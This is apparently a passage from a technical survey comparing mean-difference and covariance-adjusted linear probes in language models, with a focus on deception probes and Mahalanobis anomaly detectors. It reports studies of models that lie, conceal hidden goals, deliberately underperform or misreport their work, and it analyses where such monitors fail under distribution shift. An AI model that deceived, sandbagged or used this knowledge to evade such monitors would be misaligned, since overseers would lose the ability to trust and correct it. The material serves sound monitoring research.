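Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Σ_XX w = a·Var(s), so the pattern a points along Σ_XX w. For w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, Σ_XX w = kΔμ, by the same identity that makes Σ_W and Σ_XX give the same adjusted direction. The pattern of the covariance-adjusted filter therefore points along the mean difference. In the running example, Σ_XX(5, −4) = (14, 0), which correctly places the concept in the first coordinate alone. Using Δμ = (2, 0) as the filter gives the pattern (12, 8) instead, because the score then contains enough of the nuisance feature to covary with the second coordinate too.

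*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the filter, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, and the pattern, Δμ, have the same direction when the within-class covariance is spherical. Otherwise, the largest possible angle between them depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in Σ_W. By the Kantorovich inequality, the cosine of the angle is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ). In the example, κ = 9, so the cosine must be at least 0.6, and it is actually 0.78. With κ = 10,000 the lower bound is only 0.02, so the two directions can be almost perpendicular in a layer with very uneven variances. Adding a ridge lowers κ and brings the two directions closer together, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes.

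Measurements on language models are consistent with this. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 logistic probes on activations from two models reasoning step by step. Each probe predicts whether copying an activation into a run without written reasoning leads the model to the correct answer. The probes' patterns were nearly identical to the mean differences, with a median cosine of 0.99. But the cosine between filter and pattern was only 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the filters varied more than the patterns across training splits.

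### Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes

Marks and Tegmark coined the name "mass-mean probe" for two versions of a truth probe, one with weights Δμ and one with weights Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. They wrote simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", ran three LLaMA-2 models on them, and read the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement.

Marks and Tegmark argue for the mean difference using a case like the running example. Truth shifts activations along one direction, while an unrelated feature varies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the second direction to reduce interference, so it doesn't recover the direction of truth, even though the feature and the label are uncorrelated. The mean difference does recover that direction. The tilt helps classification as long as new data contain the same interference, so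 they applied the covariance correction only when a probe's training and test statements came from the same dataset. Otherwise, they used plain Δμ.

The mean difference transferred to new datasets about as well as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but worse in the 7-billion-parameter model. None of the experiments applied the corrected version to a new dataset, so we can't tell from these results whether the correction helps or hurts transfer.

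They also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how much the model's judgement changed. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. The table averages their results over four sets of training statements.

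| Model | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Mean difference | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Mean difference | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The mean difference had a much larger effect than the other direction in the smaller model, but their effects were close in the larger one. Part of the gap may also come from the size of the steps. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same score on the corresponding probe as the average true statement. The mean difference vector is then Δμ itself, while a vector along any other direction w has length ‖Δμ‖ times the cosine between w and Δμ, which is always less than ‖Δμ‖. In the running example, the step along (5, −4) would have length 1.56 instead of 2.

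### Which probe detects concepts better

In the largest comparison by number of concepts, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the mean difference and a linear probe trained with the logistic loss had almost the same average AUROC (0.942 and 0.940). *AXBENCH* tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of them expressing it, and about 72 test passages. Some test passages were hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. The mean difference did better than the probe at layer 20 of the larger model (0.955 against 0.933) and worse at layer 31 (0.921 against 0.942).

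These tests left little room for a better probe to score higher, since even a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914. Differences in style may also have made the passages easier to tell apart, because OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote those that expressed a concept, while the Gemma models wrote the ordinary negative ones. The methods differed more when Wu and colleagues added negative passages until only about 1% of the total expressed the concept. F1, averaged over the four layers, was then 0.75 for the mean difference, 0.69 for the trained probe and 0.53 for word counts.

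RAPTOR, the method of Gao and colleagues, is logistic regression with a tuned penalty. It divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, tries a range of penalties, keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, and refits on the training and validation data together. It then converts the weights back to the original coordinates. Because of the rescaling, a very strong penalty leads to Δμ adjusted by a diagonal covariance rather than Δμ itself. Gao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with other probes on six models and six datasets, including movie reviews, factual statements and hate speech. The fixed penalty in the table is one divided by the number of training examples, the default strength in the scikit-learn library.

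| Probe | Accuracy, average over layers (%) | Accuracy, best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 74.7 | 82.7 |
| Logistic regression, fixed penalty | 78.3 | 83.6 |
| RAPTOR | 81.9 | 86.6 |

At the best layer, logistic regression with the fixed penalty scored less than one point higher than the mean difference, and tuning the penalty added another three points. An experimenter who skips the tuning could easily conclude that training a probe isn't worth the effort. The gain also depends on the task. For statements about cities, every method scored above 97% at its best layer. For hate speech in Llama-3.1-70B, RAPTOR reached 79.0%, the mean difference 72.9% and the fixed penalty 72.6%.

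When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training data, the mean difference gave a more stable direction than RAPTOR, averaged over layers. Their theoretical model explains how a penalty trades accuracy against stability, but it assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. Under that assumption, the mean difference would point the right way given enough data, so the model describes the effect of sampling noise and doesn't cover the effect of covariance.

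Neither benchmark includes the covariance-adjusted direction, and the accuracies in the RAPTOR comparison also depend on each method's threshold. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment isolates the adjustment better because it changes only λ and measures AUROC. They found an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 near λ = τ and 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of probe on one task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt and a user message with contradictory instructions, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. Each probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. At each probe's best layer, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97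 for the covariance-adjusted direction. With shuffled labels, balanced accuracy fell to about 0.5.

A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the prompts and which side gave which instruction scored 0.80. The mean difference added almost nothing to that baseline, while the covariance-adjusted direction added 17 points. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.022, hardly more than one would expect from random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

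### What a good probe reveals about the model

A high AUROC shows that a linear score can recover the label from the activations, but not that the model uses the probe's direction. Many different weight vectors could produce *RAPTOR*'s accuracy or the 0.97 above, and a filter's weights partly reflect the nuisance features it has to cancel.

The variance along a filter is similarly hard to interpret, because dividing by the covariance favours low-variance directions whatever the concept. In the running example, the filter (5, −4) accounts for 16% of the total variance and the pattern (1, 0) for 55%, although both belong to the same concept. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that the covariance-adjusted direction cleanly separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses in a Gemma model but accounts for only 0.1% of the total variance. It concludes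 that the model encodes sycophancy along a very low-variance direction, but the covariance adjustment could also explain the low figure.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) similarly reports that, in image classifiers, filters predict well whether a concept is present but do not precisely model the direction of its signal. It recommends using patterns instead to measure a network's sensitivity to a concept. Interventions on language models also suggest that a direction can predict a concept well without precisely modeling its signal. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues added their covariance-adjusted direction to Llama's activations, the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt rose only from 0.132 to 0.156.

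A direction that classifies poorly can also steer well. Marks and Tegmark trained a mean-difference probe on text that was neither true nor false, labelled only by whether its last token was likely. The probe was poor at detecting truth on many datasets, yet adding its direction in LLaMA-2-13B moved the model's answers on false statements 0.70 of the way to true. A pattern can include anything else that differs between the two classes, and some of those differences may also affect the model's answer.

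### When the label correlates with something else

So far the nuisance feature has been unrelated to the label, but in real datasets the two are often correlated. Among Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish words, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlation became −0.89. A probe trained only on the original statements could therefore do well by detecting probable text. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did do well on the original Spanish statements, but they did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative.

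Two variations of the running example show how such a correlation affects each probe. In the first, texts with the concept are also more formal, so z averages 0.5 in texts with the concept and −0.5 in texts without it. Its variance within each class is still 1. The mean difference becomes (4, 2) and the adjusted direction becomes (2, −1).

In the other variation, formality is again unrelated to the label, but a third coordinate records an artefact of the dataset's construction, perhaps a slight difference in punctuation. The class means differ by only 0.2 in this coordinate, and the variance within each class is 0.01. The mean difference, (2, 0, 0.2), gives the artefact little weight. The adjusted direction gives it a weight of 0.2/0.01 = 20, compared with 10/9 for the first coordinate. The table gives the AUROC on new data in which the correlation is the same as in training, absent or reversed.

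| Correlated feature | Probe | Same | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Mean difference | 0.865 | 0.671 | 0.413 |
| Formality | Covariance-adjusted | 0.921 | 0.827 | 0.681 |
| Artefact | Mean difference | 0.739 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Artefact | Covariance-adjusted | 0.961 | 0.736 | 0.307 |

In both cases the adjusted probe scores better on data like the training data. It also does better when formality is no longer correlated with the class, because formality varies a lot within each class and the adjustment gives it less weight. The artefact hardly varies within a class, so the adjustment gives it a large weight, as if it were an unusually reliable signal, and the probe fails badly when the artefact's correlation with the class reverses. A large ridge term would limit this weight, but the adjustment would then subtract less of the ordinary nuisance.

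If a feature follows the label exactly, neither probe can separate it from the concept. Suppose formality, z, is always 1 in texts with the concept and −1 in the others. It then has no variance within either class, so Σ_W is the identity matrix and both probes use the direction (3, 2). Their AUROC is almost 1 on such data but falls to 0.655 when formality varies independently of the label.

The training data have to include texts in which the feature and the label do not match, such as negated statements when the feature is probability and the label is truth. More texts like the existing ones would not help. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements improved transfer. The added texts reduce the feature's share of Δμ and make the feature vary within each class, so the covariance adjustment can subtract it.

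## Deception probes when the test data change

A deception probe is a classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model's output is dishonest. Developers most want such a probe when they have no other way to check the model's honesty. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* (2026) that researchers have no real examples of the case that worries them most, a highly capable model lying strategically about its goals. Researchers therefore train probes on lies they can produce on demand, but need them to detect a kind of lie that was absent from training.

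Probes easily detect the kind of lie they were trained on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Gemma-2-9B using ten deception datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, but a probe trained on standard instructed lies averaged 0.689 across datasets.

### How to train a deception probe

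The standard recipe for deception probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, a system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The experimenter then inserts the same true statement as the model's response in both cases, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The experimenter withholds the last five tokens from the probe, so it cannot rely on whether the sentence ends truthfully. Because the statement is the same in both cases, only the instruction makes the activations differ.

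The probe is a logistic regression trained to separate the two classes using single-token activations at one layer. The score for a new response is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of lies that open-weight models produced themselves, sorted by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) follows its implementation, which also trains a linear probe with the logistic loss on single tokens and averages over the response. So neither of the two best-known probes uses Δμ or Σ_W⁻¹Δμ directly, though a logistic probe can be close to either, depending on its penalty.

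Most other deception probes are logistic too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the exceptions. Zou and colleagues take the first principal component of the differences between paired honest and dishonest activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, then subtract the activation of one "yes" from that of one "no". A second probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues does much the same with a question about deception. The last two are mean differences computed from one example per class. Marks and Tegmark's plain mass-mean probe is the main exception that uses a mean difference from a whole dataset.

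How token scores are pooled affects what a probe can detect. If 10 of a response's 200 tokens contain the lie, the average score moves by only 5% of the gap between the classes. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that misreport their own work, uses the highest token score instead. That catches short lies, but it also makes long honest responses more likely to be flagged. If each token in a 200-token honest response independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the probe will flag 87% of such responses.

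Pooling also changes the covariance, because averaging over a text's tokens reduces the variation between them but not the variation between texts. A direction adjusted for the covariance of single tokens therefore loses some signal to cancel variation that averaging would have removed anyway. If the probe will score averages, it makes sense to estimate Σ_W from averages.

Validation on the training task can be misleading when choosing a layer. Von Klinski and colleagues normally picked the earliest layer with the best AUROC on held-out training data. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, this rule selected layer 4 of Llama-3.3-70B, probably because the instruction alone reveals the answer. They instead used layer 22, which did best on a separate set of role-played lies.

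### What a shift does to each probe

Suppose that the positive class in the running example is dishonest responses, and that a new setting moves some activations by a vector δ. The score of a probe w then changes by

w·δ / w·Δμ

as a share of the gap between the class means. For the covariance-adjusted direction (5, −4), the gap is 10. A move of (1, 1), along the nuisance direction, changes the score by 5 − 4 = 1, or 0.1 of the gap. A move of (1, −1) changes it by 5 + 4 = 9, or 0.9 of the gap. The mean difference reads only the first coordinate, so either move changes its score by half the gap.

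The two moves are equally long, but within each class of the training data the standard deviation is 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so the first move covers 0.47 standard deviations and the second covers 1.41. The adjustment makes the probe more robust to the kind of variation present in the training data, but more vulnerable to other kinds.

The effect on performance depends on which responses move. If a new prompt format moves every response equally, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold ends up in the wrong place. If the honest responses alone move towards the dishonest ones, the AUROC falls too. The table assumes Gaussian classes and a threshold set to give 1% false alarms before the move.

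| Move | Probe | Share of class gap | False alarms if all responses move | AUROC if only honest ones move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean difference | 0 | 1.0% | 0.736 |
| None | Covariance-adjusted | 0 | 1.0% | 0.854 |
| (1, 1) | Mean difference | 0.5 | 3.0% | 0.624 |
| (1, 1) | Covariance-adjusted | 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.829 |
| (1, −1) | Mean difference | 0.5 | 3.0% | 0.624 |
| (1, −1) | Covariance-adjusted | 0.9 | 16.2% | 0.542 |

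The mean difference is the probe least affected by the worst shift of a given Euclidean length, while the adjusted direction, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, is least affected by the worst shift of a given Mahalanobis length. A shift of Euclidean length r changes the score by at most r‖w‖/(w·Δμ) of the gap between the classes' mean scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this maximum is smallest when w points along Δμ. In the example, it is 0.50r for the mean difference and 0.64r for the adjusted direction. A shift of Mahalanobis length r changes the score by at most r√(wᵀΣ_W w)/(w·Δμ) of the gap, which is r divided by the probe's separation. This maximum is smallest for the adjusted direction because it separates the classes best. In the example, it is 0.67r for the adjusted direction and 1.12r for the mean difference.

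By the same reasoning, the ridge parameter λ can also be read as the variance that new settings add. If they add independent variation of variance λ in every direction, the within-class covariance of the test data becomes Σ_W + λI, and the best direction is (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ. At λ = τ, the moves (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the score by 0.3 and 0.7 of the gap. A λ chosen on held-out texts of the training kind will tend to be too small, because those texts don't contain the variation that new settings add. Holding out one whole kind of lie at a time gives a better estimate of how much variation to expect.

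A moderate change in the test data is enough for the mean difference to outperform the old adjusted direction. Suppose the variance along (1, −1) grows in the test data while everything else stays the same. The two probes do equally well when this variance has risen from 1 to about 3.9, roughly a doubling of the standard deviation. When it reaches 9, the test data vary equally in all directions, and the AUROC is 0.681 for the mean difference and 0.644 for the old adjusted direction.

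In the instructed pairs, the subject of the statement corresponds to (1, 1) because it varies freely within each class. Response length, tone and the presence of a fictional character hardly vary, so the covariance contains little information about them. The instruction always matches the label, so neither probe can distinguish being told to deceive from deceiving.

### The covariance of the test data

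How well a fixed probe transfers depends on the means and covariance of the new data, and two related papers measure this directly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues train a probe w_A on one dataset and a reference probe w_B on another. They compare the two by

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the total covariance of the second dataset. They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, although it weights by Σ rather than Σ⁻¹, because it compares probes rather than points. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the second dataset.

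Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, this similarity predicted the AUROC of w_A on the second dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, including pairs where the probe transferred very well, because thousands of directions in which the data barely vary contribute to the cosine but not to the scores.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) derives the relation between AUROC and the similarity. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, the classes are balanced and the reference probe is the covariance-adjusted direction for the new data, both quantities depend on s, the separation that w_A achieves on that data. For well-separated classes, AUROC is Φ(s/√2) and the similarity is about s/√(4 + s²). These functions have nearly the same shape, so AUROC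 is almost a linear function of the similarity. For example, a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79.

The R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it sounds, because a probe whose scores correlate with those of a good probe will be good too. Training the reference probe also requires labelled data of the new kind, and anyone with such data could use the reference probe itself. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used the mean difference as the reference, R² fell to 0.79. This shows only that the mean difference is a poorer reference, not that it transfers badly.

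One could adapt the probe without new labels by keeping Δμ from the training data and re-estimating the total covariance from unlabelled responses in the new setting. In the example with a variance of 9 along both diagonals, this turns the adjusted direction back towards the mean difference and recovers the AUROC of 0.681. The method relies on the difference between the class means staying the same, but for deception it often changes.

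### New kinds of lie from Liars' Bench

Moustafa and colleagues compared several probes on lies unlike those in their training data. They trained on the benchmark's standard examples plus 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations by Cundy and Gleave. They read activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of its depth and tested on four parts of *Liars' Bench*:

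- **Identity:** the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Gender secret:** a model fine-tuned to assume the user's gender denies knowing it.
- **Harmful choice:** the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context, after answering correctly elsewhere.
- **Harmful knowledge:** the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous that it does know.

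One of the probes, Truth2D, follows a method of Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), who noticed that linear truth probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated. Truth2D projects each activation onto a plane spanned by a truth direction and a polarity direction (whether the statement is affirmative or negated), then classifies the projection. It discards all directions orthogonal to this plane, so a shift along them cannot affect the score.

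The table gives the AUROC at the shallower and the deeper layer. The probes in the last column were trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half.

| Kind of lie | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Truth2D | Trained within each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
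| Harmful choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Harmful knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

Logistic regression has a higher average than the mean difference only because of the identity lies. On the other three datasets, logistic regression averages 0.36 and the mass-mean probe 0.37. In Gemma-2-27B, the averages over all four datasets are 0.50 and 0.46.

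This is only indirect evidence about covariance, because the comparison changes the whole fitting procedure, not just the covariance term. The logistic probe is fitted with 20 passes of gradient descent over the data, without inverting a covariance matrix, and it is unknown where its direction lies between Δμ, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ and a maximum-margin direction. The gap between 0.47 and 0.93 also doesn't isolate the effect of transfer, because the probes in the last column read a different activation, taken after the experimenter has asked the model whether its last response was deceptive.

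The lowest scores are the most informative. An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe separates the responses fairly well but gives honest answers the higher scores. *Liars' Bench* itself reported 0.12 on the same kind of lie with Llama-3.3-70B. The gap between the class means has reversed along the probe's direction, and cancelling nuisance variation more carefully may not correct this.

Label errors may explain some of the weaker results, including why even probes trained on harmful-choice lies reached only 0.75–0.82. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the harmful-choice data for Llama-3.3-70B, it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest.

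### Role-play and the composition of the training data

The choice of examples for the two class means seems to matter more than the other choices in building a probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the rule for selecting tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the token rule 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. All the probes used logistic regression on standardised activations, so the experiment doesn't show how much covariance matters compared with these factors.

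Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. After checking the responses by hand, they had 8,916. Most existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But only the characters gave false answers, so a probe could do this by detecting differences in the system prompt. In a second test, they therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt.

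They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction and the wrong one follows it. For example, the model has to answer in square brackets, but the correct sum appears in round ones. The table gives the AUROC for all three tests in Llama-3.3-70B. "Marks–Bürger" is a probe trained on true and false statements in chat format.

| Probe | Direction | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
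|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructed facts | Logistic | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Logistic | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | Logistic | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy–Gleave, DolusChat | Logistic | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Marks–Bürger | Logistic | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Zou, instructed facts | Principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
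| MacDiarmid, one question | Single-pair difference | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, one question | Single-pair difference | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| von Klinski | Logistic | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The logistic probes range from 0.328 to 0.976 in the second test, so the type of direction explains little of the difference. Almost all the older probes score far below chance in the third test, which suggests that they partly detect disobedience. The exception scores 0.956 there but ranks answers the wrong way round in the first test.

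The probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose differs from the Marks–Bürger probe mainly in its training data. They added yes/no questions with an instruction to always give the wrong answer, so that the obedient and likely answer is sometimes false. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements served a similar purpose. The new probe's perfect score in the last column was expected because they designed the data with that problem in mind. The 0.976 is stronger evidence because no characters of this kind appeared in training. The probe scored at least 0.900 in both character tests in all three models.

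Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role. One can object that an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying. If lying requires an intent to deceive, some of the low scores in the second test would not be errors.

### Several directions for deception

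Reversed scores are easier to understand if models represent different kinds of dishonesty along different directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and each probe transferred well to the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did no better when the user had asked for false statements, so that telling the truth went against the user's expectations.

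A probe trained on all the types together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so a shared direction exists, but training on one type does not isolate it. After the researchers removed the shared directions by repeatedly training a probe and projecting out its direction, they could still find directions that worked for one type but were nearly useless for the others.

Post-training may increase this separation. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

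Natarajan and colleagues argue that probes should be matched to the threat because lies vary. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best single probe raised the average AUROC across all the datasets from 0.689 to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset with hindsight raised it to 0.797. On artificial test sets for each type, the matching probe ranked among the top three of 16 in only half the cases, so the types of deception people name correspond only loosely to the model's directions. Zhang and colleagues similarly train separate logistic probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording in agents' reports.

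The alternative is to train one detector on many kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues tried this with 1,000 DolusChat samples, but a mixture of all three lie types was not the best training set for any test. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data and found that detection of agents secretly pursuing a side task improved as the training set grew. With 1,000 examples, a probe may not have enough data to find what several kinds of lie have in common.

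### Recall when false alarms must be rare

A monitor that runs on every response can tolerate few false alarms, and AUROC is a poor guide to how it will perform at such a strict threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-play dataset with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe judges each response by its average token score, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the Alpaca responses, which gives longer responses more weight. With the threshold set from the response averages, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

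Thresholds can also fail when the kind of lie changes. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to conceal a behaviour or a belief, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they knew what they were concealing. From prompted lies to these fine-tuned models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.85 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The probe kept much of its ability to rank deceptive responses above honest ones, but the threshold no longer separated the two well. The same happens to the adjusted probe in the running example when every response moves along (1, −1).

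Fixing recall instead makes the errors appear as false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a logistic probe to decide which responses needed an expensive check during training. When the probe's training data came from a different dataset than the responses, false alarms could rise to impractical levels.

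The best result so far comes from *Telling FIBS*. Two fine-tuned models deny having the same hidden goal, and only one of them is lying. With a threshold carried over from the training data, the probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. This probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers, so its success does not show what a linear direction could do. (Another probe in that paper includes "covariance" in its name. It uses the way activations vary over the tokens of one response as evidence, and does not correct a mean difference.)

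### Has anyone changed only the covariance?

No published study appears to compare Δμ with Σ_W⁻¹Δμ on deception data while holding everything else fixed. The cleanest comparison on a related task is in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which covers detecting hallucinations, where a model is wrong but not necessarily dishonest. The mean difference reached an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.920 for the covariance-adjusted direction with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and 0.952 for logistic regression without a penalty. Adjusting for covariance thus closed nearly three quarters of the gap between the mean difference and logistic regression.

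Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared the mean difference, the covariance-adjusted direction and logistic regression for transfer between types of truth, and chose logistic regression with a weak penalty. But they based this choice on true and false statements, and tested only the chosen method on deception. Cooney and colleagues included both the mean difference and logistic regression in their search for the best settings, but did not report how each performed on the new lies.

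The missing experiment would take little compute. It would keep the training responses, layer and pooling fixed, vary λ from near zero to very large values, and measure AUROC and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate on each kind of lie left out of training. If the running example is a good guide, a small λ should work better when the new lies differ from the old ones mainly in ways that already varied in training, such as their subject, and a large λ should work better when they differ in something that was nearly constant in the training data.

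## Detecting unusual activations with Mahalanobis distance

Supervised deception probes need examples of lies. An anomaly detector needs only activations from behaviour that developers trust, so it could in principle catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. The standard version uses the Mahalanobis distance and takes three steps:

1. Run the model on trusted texts, record the activations at one layer, and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ, with shrinkage if there are few texts.
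2. Score each new activation by D², its squared Mahalanobis distance from μ.
3. Set a threshold using trusted texts left out of the fit, for example at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

In the running example, suppose developers trust one of the two classes, and two new activations differ from its mean by (3, 3) and (2, −2). The first is farther away in Euclidean distance (4.24 against 2.83) but nearer in Mahalanobis distance (1.41 against 2.83), because the class's standard deviation is three times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). If the class is Gaussian, 37% of its members have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first point, but only 1.8% have a larger one than the second. A Mahalanobis threshold of 2.45, which flags 5% of trusted activations, would flag only the second point.

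### What it costs to have no labels

After whitening, D² is the sum of d squared coordinates. If the trusted activations are Gaussian, each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). In 4,096 dimensions, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90.

Now suppose that some misbehaviour shifts activations by a fixed vector of squared Mahalanobis length r². The mean of D² rises by r² and its variance rises to 2d + 4r². A sum of so many terms is nearly Gaussian, so

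AUROC ≈ Φ(r² / (2√(d + r²))).

A shift with r² = 100 gives an AUROC of about 0.78. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detector catches about 11% of the shifted activations. Yet the shift is 10 standard deviations long, so a probe trained on labelled activations would separate the two groups almost perfectly along it. The detector reaches an AUROC of 0.95 at a shift of 14.7 standard deviations, while the probe reaches it at 2.3.

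The detector does worse because it adds up the noise from thousands of directions in which nothing has changed. If the activations had only 32 dimensions and the shift lay within them, the detector's AUROC would also be close to 1.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured a similar loss in four image classifiers. They computed principal components from familiar and unfamiliar images together, then kept the number of components, from 32 to 256, that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing the components required the unfamiliar images, and the best components for one set made detection worse on others. A developer who doesn't know what the misbehaviour will look like can't make this choice in advance.

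### Diagonal, partial and two-class versions

The squared distance splits into one term for each principal component:

D² = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the displacement along component i and λᵢ is the variance of trusted activations along it. Some detectors use only part of this sum, and others replace Σ with its diagonal. The table shows how these choices affect the two points from the running example.

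| Distance | (3, 3) | (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| Mahalanobis, full covariance | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Mahalanobis, diagonal covariance | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| First principal component only | 1.41 | 0 |
| Second principal component only | 0 | 2.83 |

Like the Euclidean distance, the diagonal version ranks the two points in the wrong order because it ignores the correlation between the coordinates. The version with only the leading component can't detect the second point.

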